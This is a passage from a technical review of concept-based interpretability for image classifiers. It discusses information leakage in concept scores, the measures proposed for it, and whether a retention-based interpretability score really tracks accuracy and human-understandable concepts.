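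Lockhart and colleagues explain this with an artificial dataset called "blobs", which has four clouds of points on a plane. The concept is which side of a line a point lies on. Each side has one cloud with each label, so the label is still a 50–50 guess for someone who knows only the concept. A network trained to predict the concept gives a higher score to points further beyond the line. Since the two clouds on each side lie at different distances from the line, the score also helps to distinguish the labels.

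They predicted the label of each test point from the three training points with the most similar scores. The table shows the accuracy with the network's graded scores, with those scores rounded to yes or no, and with an average of many rounded scores. To get the average, they ran the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and rounded the scores each time.

| Data | Graded | Yes or no | Averaged yes or no |
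|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs with an uninformative concept | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Blobs where the concept is always absent | 98.1% | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Digits without 3s and 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| All digits | 64.2% | 59.6% | 59.8% |
| Blobs where doubt about the concept reveals the label | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

In the first three rows, rounding lowers accuracy to about the level of guessing. The result for all digits is also close to the accuracy possible from the concepts alone. About a fifth of the digits are 3s or 4s, for which the concepts determine the answer, and guessing on the rest would bring the total to about 60%.

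The last row shows that rounding can remove useful information. In this case, all points with one of the labels lie where nobody could determine the concept, so a score near 0.5 is informative for a legitimate reason. A single yes-or-no answer loses this uncertainty, but the average preserves most of it without raising accuracy on the first set of blobs. The average worked less well on data where the concept was only slightly ambiguous, reaching 59.5% accuracy against 99.5% for graded scores.

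Lockhart and colleagues attribute leakage entirely to graded scores. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, disagree, noting that Mahinpei and co-workers also found a weaker form with yes-or-no scores. Yes-or-no scores can leak if a detector's mistakes depend on the label. For example, a detector might answer "striped" for every zebra, including one covered in mud. With many concepts, such mistakes could add up to a lot of information, since 112 yes-or-no answers can hold up to 112 bits and identifying one of 200 bird species takes fewer than 8.

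### Measuring the extra information

If researchers have the true concept labels, they can compare what the scores reveal with what the concepts reveal. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept i as

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

where c_i is the true concept, ĉ_i is its score and y is the label. With the four animals, the label has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing about the stripes provides 1 bit and the graded score provides 2, so CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The overall figure is the average over all concepts.

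Their second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the two true concepts do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

It is above zero if, for example, the "striped" and "has a mane" scores are more closely related than stripes and manes are in the photographs.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compare classifiers instead. Earlier researchers had measured how much label accuracy a model retained when it could use only irrelevant concepts. Debole and colleagues extend this to the whole list. They sort the k concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the label, weakest first. Then they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the predicted scores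 for the same concepts. Repeating this for every ℓ gives

LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(F_predicted(ℓ) − F_true(ℓ), 0) / (kZ).

F is the F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, and Z is 1 minus the average of F_true, which makes the maximum LEAK 1. Suppose there are two concepts. With only the first, F_true is 0.5 and F_predicted is 0.8. With both, F_true and F_predicted are each 0.9. The average gap is 0.15, and dividing it by Z, which is 0.3, gives a LEAK of 0.5.

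They used this and other measures to test models that learn concepts from vision-language models such as CLIP instead of human labels. Label performance and concept quality were not strongly correlated, and models often predicted the right label from poor concepts.

Makonnen and colleagues measure the label information that the scores add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

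They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores and comparing their average losses. In the animal example the result is 1 bit. On artificial data where they controlled the leakage, the estimate rose and fell with it in nearly all settings. The estimate was less stable on small or noisy datasets and was occasionally negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

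These measures can give different results when a score doesn't track the concept it is named after. Suppose the "striped" score indicates only whether there is grass. It then provides 1 bit about the species, as much as stripes would, so CTL is zero. LEAK is also zero, because the two classifiers do equally well. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues still gives 1 bit, since stripes and grass together identify the animal. Low CTL therefore doesn't show that a score tracks its concept. CTL is also computed for one score at a time, so it misses label information that is available only from a combination of scores, as with the coin flips of Yeh and colleagues.

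The conditional measure is uninformative when the concept labels identify the class, because H(y | c) is then zero and so is the measure, whatever the scores contain. This happens in the version of the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues prepared, where every photograph of a species has the same 112 attribute labels and these identify the species.

All these measures require true concept labels. The 4,751 ImageNet phrases don't have any, so nobody can apply the measures directly to a retention rate based on those phrases.

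### Correcting concepts by hand

Replacing concept scores with the true values also tests for leakage. If the label depends only on the concepts, accuracy should rise, but in a model with leakage it may fall, as Almudévar and colleagues found.

Parisini and colleagues corrected every concept and compared the model's accuracy with that of a final classifier trained on the true concepts. They selected pairs of models that looked nearly identical by ordinary measures. TabularToy is an artificial table of numbers, and the other two datasets contain artificial images of simple shapes. In each pair below, the second model has the higher CTL and ICL.

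| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 99.3% / 99.5% | 99.0% / 99.1% | 0 / 30.1 points |
| dSprites | 99.3% / 99.2% | 96.5% / 96.5% | 0 / 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 / 67.4 points |

The two 3dshapes models predict every concept and every label correctly, but the second was trained with a tenth of the weight on the concepts. Retained accuracy and concept accuracy are the same for both models, even though one of them can't use the true concepts properly.

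Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and ICL's from 0.41 to 0.86. The range for an older measure, which involves training extra networks to predict one concept from another's score, was −0.06 to 0.82. CTL's correlation was weakest on photographs of skin lesions, where CTL accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall. Parisini and colleagues also warn that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak, so the shortfall is an imperfect standard for judging their measures.

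Accuracy could also fall after a correction because the true concept labels are a poor fit for the task. To separate these explanations, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, "corrected" models with their own predictions instead of the true labels. If a model gave "striped" a probability of 0.85, they replaced it with a yes. This kept the model's prediction about the concept and removed only the exact probability.

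The images show fictional robots of two types, and a known rule links body parts to type. The table shows the change in accuracy on the robots whose concepts were replaced, averaged over three limits on the number of concepts. The models in the last three rows learned their concepts from CLIP's scores.

| Concept list | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
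| Concepts people would list from a sample | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

In the first two rows, the final classifier was trained on true yes-or-no values, so replacing its inputs with yes-or-no answers did not lower accuracy. For the last two lists, replacing the inputs with the true values lowered accuracy as much as using the model's own answers. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage.

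They found a similar pattern in photographs of 25 bird species, though they ran this test only once. The accuracy of a model with human-labelled attributes rose from 39.6% to 70.6% after they corrected every concept. A model that learned the attributes from CLIP started at 84.8% and fell to 44.5% after the same correction. The second model would look far better if measured by retained accuracy. This is relevant to Shen and colleagues' phrase scores, which also come from CLIP.

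There may be less leakage than that fall suggests, however. To correct a concept in the CLIP-based model, the researchers set its score near the top or bottom of its usual range. When they do this for every concept, the classifier receives a combination of extreme scores unlike anything in its training data, and might misclassify it even without leakage. Training a new classifier on yes-or-no scores would avoid this problem.

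### A leakage score near zero

A model can also avoid leakage in its concept scores by not using those scores. Skirzyński and colleagues measured CTL and ICL for four designs on the robots, using the list of concepts that people would compile from a sample. The list covers only six of the ten foot shapes.

| Design | CTL | ICL | Accuracy before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% |
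| CEM (a learned vector for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% |
| ProbCBM (a probability distribution for each concept) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% |
| ECBM (concepts and label learned together) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% |

The leakage figures come from a single training run, but ECBM's design explains its low values. Until someone corrects a concept, ECBM predicts the label from its encoding of the image rather than from the concept scores. Label information can therefore bypass the scores, so CTL and ICL don't detect it.

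After a correction, ECBM switches to predicting from its concepts. When a language model wrote the concept list, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered ECBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 67.6%. The concepts had contributed much less than one would infer from the original accuracy.

Shen and colleagues' retention rate avoids this problem because their classifier receives only the concept scores. For models that also receive image information by other routes, a simple check would be to shuffle the concept scores among images and see whether accuracy falls, which it would not for ECBM.

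### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model that must predict accurately needs another way to get the missing information.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They assume that one can divide each concept's representation into a part C̄_i, which a user overwrites when correcting the concept, and a remainder R_i. With Y as the label, X as the image and C as the true concepts, the conditions are

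I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i).

The first means that the remainders together supply all the label information that the concepts lack. In the second, −i stands for all concepts except concept i, and Ĉ for their full representations. The second means that concept i's own contribution to the label stays in the part that the user overwrites, so a correction changes this contribution and leaves the extra information intact.

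To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for getting the label wrong after all the concepts have been set to their true values. He proves that, under certain assumptions, this leads to the first condition. For the second, he only hypothesizes that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from where users set it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

He tested the idea on the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 attributes. A model trained to use only those concepts reached 47.61% accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed numbers, trained with the penalty, reached 73.31%, and its concept predictions were about as good (average AUC 93.65%, against 93.90%). Correcting concepts also raised this hybrid's accuracy, but it hardly changed the accuracy of a large hybrid trained without the penalty. This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always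 makes corrections useless.

Espinosa Zarlenga also asked whether the hybrid uses concepts in the same way as the model without leakage. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two final classifiers. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 that matched between two training runs of the model without leakage. Without the penalty, an average of 2.01 matched.

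This comparison leaves out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed numbers. Many small weights can together have more effect than the top five, as in LaBo's explanation of the brightly coloured bird. The unnamed numbers evidently matter, because the hybrid with several concepts corrected was more accurate than the other model with all 22 corrected. The overlap shows that the hybrid uses its concepts in familiar ways, but not that those concepts account for its decisions.

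He replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete. But he blurs an important difference. If a linear classifier receives only 22 concept scores, a reader can work out every prediction, including the wrong ones, from those scores and their weights. The hybrid can give different labels to two birds with identical concept scores, and the concepts don't explain why.

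The robot experiments suggest another limit, because the missing information leaked into CEM's vectors in a form that a model trained on familiar robots could not reliably use. A probe trained on the vectors for unfamiliar foot types could tell pointed feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on familiar types were only 30 to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

### What each side implies for a retention rate

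If leakage is a defect, researchers should report a second retention rate that restricts the information in the scores. They could get it by training the decoder on scores rounded to yes or no. For the four animals, the two rates would be 100% and 50%, and the gap would show how much of the accuracy depends on the exact scores. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because rounding also discards justified doubt and real differences of degree, such as the length of a beak. Where human labels for the concepts exist, training a decoder on them would show more directly how much accuracy the named properties support.

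If leakage is acceptable, a high retention rate still shows that the scores are useful inputs, but it isn't evidence that the concept list is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence doesn't fully cover the scores in Shen and colleagues' test, because his conditions require a separate place for the extra information. In their test, each concept has a single number, so correcting the concept erases any extra information that number contains.

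Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc models can include a second classifier that works on the raw representation. Researchers who use it should report retention with and without it, because the accuracy it adds can come from outside the concept scores. Retention without it could still include leakage, because the concept scores are graded rather than binary.

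## The reported link between accuracy and interpretability

Leakage and random concepts affect how high a retention score is, but scores that are too high for every network could still rank the networks correctly. Shen and colleagues' main claim depends on such a ranking. They report that networks with more accurate representations also have a higher IIS, and that fine-tuning a network to raise its IIS makes it more accurate. They conclude that developers can improve accuracy and interpretability together.

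### Fourteen image networks

On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues computed the IIS of their 14 networks with each of the four concept libraries. On CUB-200, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used only the GPT-3 phrases. They describe a positive correlation between accuracy and IIS in every case, based on scatter plots rather than a correlation coefficient.

Their most detailed figures are for the ResNets on the bird photographs. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers.

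| Network | Accuracy | IIS | Scores unchanged | Concepts merged | Other fit | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.39% | 0.695 | 0.769 | 0.664 | 0.756 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-34 | 64.22% | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.675 | 0.774 | 0.298 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.01% | 0.766 | 0.809 | 0.721 | 0.789 | 0.340 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.13% | 0.776 | 0.816 | 0.732 | 0.802 | 0.352 |
| ResNet-152 | 68.00% | 0.780 | 0.828 | 0.742 | 0.805 | 0.354 |

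The last four columns give the IIS under variations of the method. "Scores unchanged" zeroes the same concepts but leaves the other scores unchanged. "Concepts merged" shortens the library by clustering similar concepts. "Other fit" uses LF-CBM's loss function to find the phrase vectors. "Least similar" keeps the concepts that match the image worst instead of best.

The five networks rank in the same order in every column, and the correlation between accuracy and the standard IIS is 0.99. However, the networks are all versions of one design, and anything else that grows with depth would also correlate with accuracy. The largest step, from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50, also widens the representation from 512 numbers to 2,048. This gives the least-squares fit more numbers to work with, so the phrase vectors may follow CLIP's scores more closely. The extra width could also weaken the trend, because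 370 phrases cover a smaller share of a wider space.

On three more datasets, the IIS again rose between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, from 0.949 to 0.976 for human actions, from 0.934 to 0.957 for textures and from 0.912 to 0.915 for skin lesions. Shen and colleagues list no accuracies next to these scores, so the figures only show a link with depth. They also give no estimate of random variation, and the 0.003 rise for skin lesions could easily be noise.

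For video, they ran an object detector on Kinetics-400, a dataset of human action clips, and grouped the detected objects into concepts. They report the same trend for networks from eight earlier papers, including SlowFast and VideoMAE.

Comparing a model with itself over the course of training is cleaner, because the architecture, data and representation width stay fixed. After the misleadingly high scores at the start, the IIS of a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B rose with accuracy, mostly late in training. Shen and colleagues also find that retention rises with accuracy at each sparsity ratio, so the trend doesn't come only from the large weight the IIS gives to long explanations.

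### Exceptions between architectures

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is less regular across different designs. On ImageNet, ViT-B is less accurate than Swin-T (80.58% against 81.46%) but retains more of its accuracy (97.42% against 96.63%).

The results on the bird photographs are a bigger exception. ViT-B reaches 75.9% accuracy with an IIS of 0.764. The three larger ResNets are about eight to nine points less accurate, but their IIS is slightly higher, from 0.766 to 0.780. The ViT-B figures come from a separate table, so this comparison assumes that both tables use the same library and settings. If they do, architecture can affect IIS more than a large difference in accuracy does.

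ViT-L has the highest accuracy and retention of the five ViT and Swin networks for which Shen and colleagues list both, but it differs from ViT-B in more than size. Its weights come from SWAG, which pre-trained networks to predict the hashtags on social-media photographs and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The other networks learned from ImageNet alone. Predicting hashtags might organise a representation around words, which would help on a measure that uses phrases. ViT-L also takes larger input images, which make details such as a beak or a pattern of feathers easier to make out.

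Shen and colleagues also compare the ordinary ViT-B with the version from CLIP, which scores higher on the birds in both accuracy (80.6%) and IIS (0.808). But CLIP also produced the labels for the phrase vectors. Those labels are a linear function of CLIP's image vector, so the fit should be almost perfect if the CLIP version being tested is the one that produced them. Other networks can only approximate the labels. CLIP's IIS could therefore be higher because it is measured against its own scores.

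### Keeping the wrong concepts

Shen and colleagues take the four variations on the birds as evidence that the correlation is a property of the representations and not of one cut-off rule. The figures support this, but the "least similar" column also suggests that the trend doesn't depend on relevant concepts.

Under that rule, a classifier might have to identify a hummingbird from its scores for "webbed feet" and "a long neck". The IIS falls sharply, from 0.695 to 0.284 for ResNet-18, so relevant concepts clearly help any given network retain accuracy. But the reversed scores still rise from 0.284 to 0.354 across the five networks, and their correlation with accuracy is also 0.99. The networks would rank the same whether the classifier had the most or the least relevant concepts.

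This isn't a test with meaningless concepts, because an absent feature can be informative. A bird without webbed feet, for example, is probably not a duck. Shen and colleagues also report no ratings by people. Without these or a random-concept control, the data don't show whether more accurate networks organise their representations around nameable properties or just separate the classes so well that almost any set of directions preserves the differences.

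### Why well-separated classes retain more

A simple model shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose the representations of two equally common classes form round clouds with the same spread, and d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The best classifier classifies a share Φ(d/2) of the images correctly, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Suppose also that projecting onto the concepts shrinks d by a tenth in every network.

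| Distance d | Raw accuracy | Accuracy from concepts | Retention | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 53.6% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 81.6% | 97.0% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

The projection does the same damage in every row, but retention is higher at a distance of 4 than at 2. When the clouds are far apart, few images lie near the boundary, so moving the clouds slightly closer together changes few answers. Subtracting chance removes the high value in the first row but leaves the rise from the second row to the third. As the classes separate, the plain ratio starts high, falls and then rises again, much like the IIS during training.

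The model doesn't prove that separation causes the trend, because real networks have many classes with irregular clouds, and a projection may damage one network more than another. But this explanation is easy to test with a library of random strings. If separation explains the trend, more accurate networks should still have a higher IIS. If the trend disappears, nameable properties are probably responsible for it.

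This kind of robustness shows how well a representation's classes can be told apart after compression. Calling it interpretability requires some evidence that the compressed description means something. A defender of the IIS could reasonably argue that the robustness is still useful, because people can describe a representation only roughly and it helps them if the classes can be told apart from a rough description.

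### Fine-tuning for a higher score

Shen and colleagues also ask whether raising the IIS makes a network more accurate. Computing the full score after every training step would take too long, so they use a simplified version. They add a second classifier to the network and minimise

L(y, h(x)) + L(y, g(C_ℓᵀx)),

where L is the usual classification loss, y is the true label and x is the representation. The first classifier, h, works on x directly. The second, g, works on 200 projections of x after the cut-off rule has zeroed 10% of them. Gradients from both terms change the whole network.

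Training chooses the 200 directions in the matrix C_ℓ freely, and nobody names them or matches them to phrases or images, so they aren't concept vectors. The added term therefore rewards a representation whose classes are easy to separate using 180 of 200 learned numbers, whether or not those numbers mean anything.

| Network | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.66% | 77.36% | 1.70 |
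| Swin-T | 81.46% | 81.80% | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.42% | 82.63% | 0.21 |
| ViT-B | 80.58% | 81.07% | 0.49 |

The networks trained for 200 more epochs (passes through the data). The recipe included label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Both techniques often raise accuracy by themselves. Shen and colleagues don't report a run with the same recipe but without the added term, so nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from that term. The newer networks were probably already benefiting from techniques like these, which would explain why the older ResNet-50 gained the most.

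Their other experiments on ResNet-50 vary the added term but never remove it. With 100 epochs of training, they tried several sparsity ratios.

| Share of projections set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76.62% |
| 10% | 77.07% |
| 50% | 76.95% |
| 90% | 76.67% |

More than two thirds of the best gain appears when the rule zeroes nothing. Keeping only 20 projections active, which would give the shortest explanations, adds almost nothing to that gain. Training length matters at least as much. With 200 projections and a ratio of 10%, accuracy was 76.72% after 50 epochs, 77.07% after 100 and 77.36% after 200.

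The original IIS, with real concepts, rose only from 0.9533 to 0.9583. Most of that rise came in the first 40 epochs, when accuracy improved by 0.78 points. Over the remaining 160 epochs, accuracy improved by another 0.92 points while the IIS rose by 0.001. If more accurate networks retain more of their accuracy anyway, even fine-tuning unrelated to concepts should raise the IIS somewhat.

The fine-tuned network was also a better starting point for image segmentation, the task of outlining the objects in a scene. It raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 40.60% to 42.35%. This shows that the improvement extends beyond classification, but the comparison is missing the same control.

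Shen and colleagues suggest that the second classifier works as regularization, pushing task information into a simpler form with fewer dimensions. That explanation seems plausible and doesn't involve human concepts. They list as limitations that they have not investigated the mechanism behind the correlation and that they maximised only the simplified score.

### The older view that interpretability costs accuracy

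Shen and colleagues contrast their finding with a common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. That belief mostly concerns models whose developers impose concepts during training. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes how such models lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. One of the paper's tasks is to sort photographs of faces into 256 classes, with only six yes-or-no concepts. Six such answers have 64 possible combinations, so a model that uses nothing else can't tell all the classes apart.

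Adding unnamed numbers to the bottleneck can restore the accuracy, but they found that this makes corrections by users much less effective. Their alternative gives each concept two learned vectors, c⁺ for when it is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. If the model gives the concept a probability p, the classifier receives the mixture

p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

A user who corrects the concept sets p to 1 or 0. The paper reports accuracy equal to or better than that of ordinary networks, and a stronger response to corrections than in standard bottleneck models. The vectors can hold much more than one yes-or-no answer, so leakage may again explain the gain in accuracy.

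The trade-off and Shen and colleagues' correlation can both be real, because the trade-off is the accuracy a network loses when it is restricted to concepts, and the correlation is about how that loss varies between networks. Shen and colleagues also found that concept scores gave lower accuracy than the raw representation for each of the five networks in their ImageNet comparison, and that retention fell as they allowed fewer concepts. But ViT-L, the better network, lost only 1.14 accuracy points, compared with 2.08 for ViT-B.

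Whatever the IIS measures, anyone who wants a classifier based on concept scores can usually get a more accurate one by starting from a more accurate network. On ImageNet, replacing ViT-B with ViT-L raised the accuracy of Shen and colleagues' concept classifier by 8.35 points. Replacing LF-CBM with their method on the same network added only 0.56 points for ViT-B and 1.33 for ViT-L. Their record accuracy of 86.85%, compared with 83.97% for LaBo, may therefore come more from the network than from how they use concepts.

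Other researchers also dispute that interpretability has to reduce accuracy, but they use different definitions. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that monosemantic features, which each respond to one consistent thing, make models more robust. A network could have these features without a high retention rate on a list of phrases, or vice versa.

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) studies models that pass some information through a side channel that bypasses the concepts. It argues that a completeness score doesn't capture how interpretable the representation is. Completeness compares the label information in the concepts alone with that in the concepts and side channel together, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the side channel. A model could have concepts that are sufficient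 for the task and still base its answers on the uninterpretable side channel, so the paper proposes a separate score for independence from it.

### Reverse probing

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, reverse the usual probe by predicting the representation from the concepts. They rank representations this way, without measuring how much accuracy is retained.

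They first use k-means to sort the images into K clusters with similar representations. They then label every image with many concepts, including objects, scenes, materials, textures and photographic style, mostly by running classifiers that other researchers had trained for each purpose. Finally, they train a linear model to predict an image's cluster from its concept labels. The score is

I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts).

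They estimate the second term from the model's average loss on new images. A high score means the network groups images in ways the concepts can predict. Because the score grows with the number of clusters, K, they use the same K for every network.

In one of their examples, a representation puts red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in four separate clusters, but no straight line divides red from blue. An ordinary linear probe for colour then does no better than guessing. The reverse probe still succeeds, because each cluster matches one combination of colour and shape.

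Reverse probing also penalises structure that people have no name for, which does not affect retained accuracy. Suppose a network sorts photographs into four equally common clusters, by whether they show a zebra or a horse and by some quirk of the camera. The clusters have an entropy of 2 bits, and a list of animal concepts accounts for only 1 bit. If the label is the animal, the same concepts could retain 100% of the accuracy. Reverse probing is therefore better for measuring how much of the whole representation people can describe, while retained accuracy is better for measuring how much they can describe of the part that matters to one task.

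Random directions can't raise the reverse score, because it doesn't use concept vectors. Labels assigned to images at random wouldn't help predict clusters either. But the measure depends on which labels are chosen and how accurately the classifiers assign them. A network that groups images by a real property the labels don't cover would score lower.

Laina and colleagues applied the method mainly to self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels. It ranked them similarly, but not identically, to ordinary linear probes, and networks that learn by clustering images generally did better. This result, from a quite different measure, gives some support to a link between accuracy and interpretability. However, part of the agreement comes from the method itself, because ImageNet's classes are among the concepts, so a network that separates those classes well should score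 highly on both measures. The score also begins with clustering, so it may favour networks that learned by forming clusters.

### Rankings by other measures

As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have replicated, used or directly criticized the IIS in published work. The instructions for the code that Shen and colleagues released don't cover the fine-tuning experiment, so repeating it would take more work. Other researchers have compared similar networks with different measures, and most of their results don't show the same link.

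Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested six vision transformers with 377 participants. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders and asked people to predict where a feature would respond in a new image or to describe it in words. Interpretability didn't correlate with performance on any benchmark they examined. But with only six networks, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so their data can't rule out a moderate link.

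On Colin and colleagues' location task, where chance is 50, the small supervised transformer scored 80.3 and the base-sized one 86, which fits the trend Shen and colleagues found within a family. But CLIP scored 79.7, below the supervised network of the same size, whereas it scores higher than that network on Shen and colleagues' IIS. The two groups used different images and concepts, so neither result refutes the other. Still, a developer choosing the more interpretable of these two networks would pick a different one depending on which result they used. Colin and colleagues found that interpretability was associated with how tightly a feature's responses were concentrated in one part of the image, and with how well the representation matched people's broad categories.

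A 2023 study with human participants, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared the interpretability of individual units in nine networks and found no benefit from larger models or datasets. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated this kind of test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* and applied it to 835 vision models. They report a negative correlation between accuracy and the interpretability of units, both across models and during training.

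These results and the IIS trend could both be true, because the results concern individual units while IIS measures whole representations. For example, rotating a representation can make its units harder to interpret but doesn't change its retention rate.

Even measures of the same kind of object can give conflicting results. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares standard measures for sparse autoencoders trained on vision networks, including several meant to capture interpretability. Only three pairs of measures correlate more than moderately, and only one of those has the strong positive correlation one would expect. A network's interpretability ranking can therefore depend on the measure used.

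## Whether people can understand what is retained

Measuring a retention rate does not involve people. A high rate means that someone understands the representation only if that person recognises the concepts, can see in the image what the scores indicate, has few enough concepts to think about, and can use them to predict or correct the model's answer.

| Condition | What the retention rate tests |
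|---|---|
| People recognise the concepts | Nothing, because the calculation ignores the names |
| The scores match what people see | Nothing directly, because a misnamed score can be just as useful to a classifier |
| There are few enough concepts | Accuracy with a short list, but only at the highest sparsity ratios, which hardly affect the IIS |
| A person can predict or correct the answer | Whether a trained classifier can predict the label |

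Whether people recognise a concept and whether its score matches the image are separate conditions. Everyone may know what "a long beak" is, even if the vector with that name varies with the colour of the water. Knab and colleagues similarly distinguish what a concept means from how a model detects it.

### Rotating a representation

The rotation test in *Network Dissection* shows most clearly that a network can stay as accurate while its units match fewer recognisable concepts. *Network Dissection* matches single units to concepts using Broden, a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method marks the places in the images where the unit's output is in its top 0.5%. It then measures how much this area overlaps with the pixels labelled with a given concept, and divides the overlap by the combined area of the two. A unit counts as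 a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

The researchers also asked people to judge the labels. At the deepest layer they examined, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. At the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The count is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to what people see, and it misses any concept that Broden doesn't include.

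The test took an AlexNet trained to recognise places and applied a random rotation Q, which replaced each of the 256 units with a weighted mixture of them all. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%. If most directions in the representation stood for something recognisable, the mixtures would have matched about as many concepts as the original units did.

A linear classifier can't detect this change. If it computes wᵀx from the original representation x, it can get the same value from the rotated one by changing its weights from w to Qw:

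(Qw)ᵀ(Qx) = wᵀQᵀQx = wᵀx.

The last step holds because QᵀQ is the identity matrix for any rotation. Training searches all possible weights, so it can reach Qw just as it can reach w. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that this works in practice with the non-linear upper layers of AlexNet. They froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original representation and to 51.7% with the rotated one. They conclude that researchers must measure interpretability separately from accuracy.

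Networks with similar accuracy can also differ in interpretability without a deliberate rotation. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the outputs of each layer during training, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detected concepts dropped considerably. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network's axes to rotate during training. Among newer networks, Colin and colleagues found that DINOv2 and SigLIP were about as accurate on ImageNet as CLIP, but people scored roughly 8 points lower on DINOv2 and SigLIP when predicting where a network's features would respond.

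Some evidence from Network Dissection fits the trend Shen and colleagues report. Deeper designs detected more concepts, with ResNet detecting the most and AlexNet the fewest. But the designs also differ in their number of units, and VGG, an older design, had the highest share of units that detected a distinct concept.

### Fixed concept vectors and a cap

A defender of the retention rate could reply that a rotation hides concepts only from someone who reads one unit at a time. Shen and colleagues' concept vectors rotate with the representation, so the cut-off rule keeps the same concepts, retention doesn't change at any sparsity ratio, and someone who reads concept scores loses nothing. This is a good reply if "interpretable" means that recognisable directions exist somewhere in the representation. But because retention doesn't change under rotation, the IIS can't be used to tell whether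 the network's own units match anything people recognise.

The argument changes if the concept vectors stay fixed while the representation rotates. Suppose each of four units counts as a concept, and four classes have these representations:

| Class | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Tiger | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| Horse | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
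| Gorilla | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

With all four scores, a linear classifier identifies every animal before and after the rotation. At a sparsity ratio of 0.75, the one non-zero score before the rotation is kept and still identifies the animal. After the rotation, all four scores are the same size, so none exceeds the cut-off and they all become zero. The classifier's accuracy then falls from 100% to chance, which is 25%.

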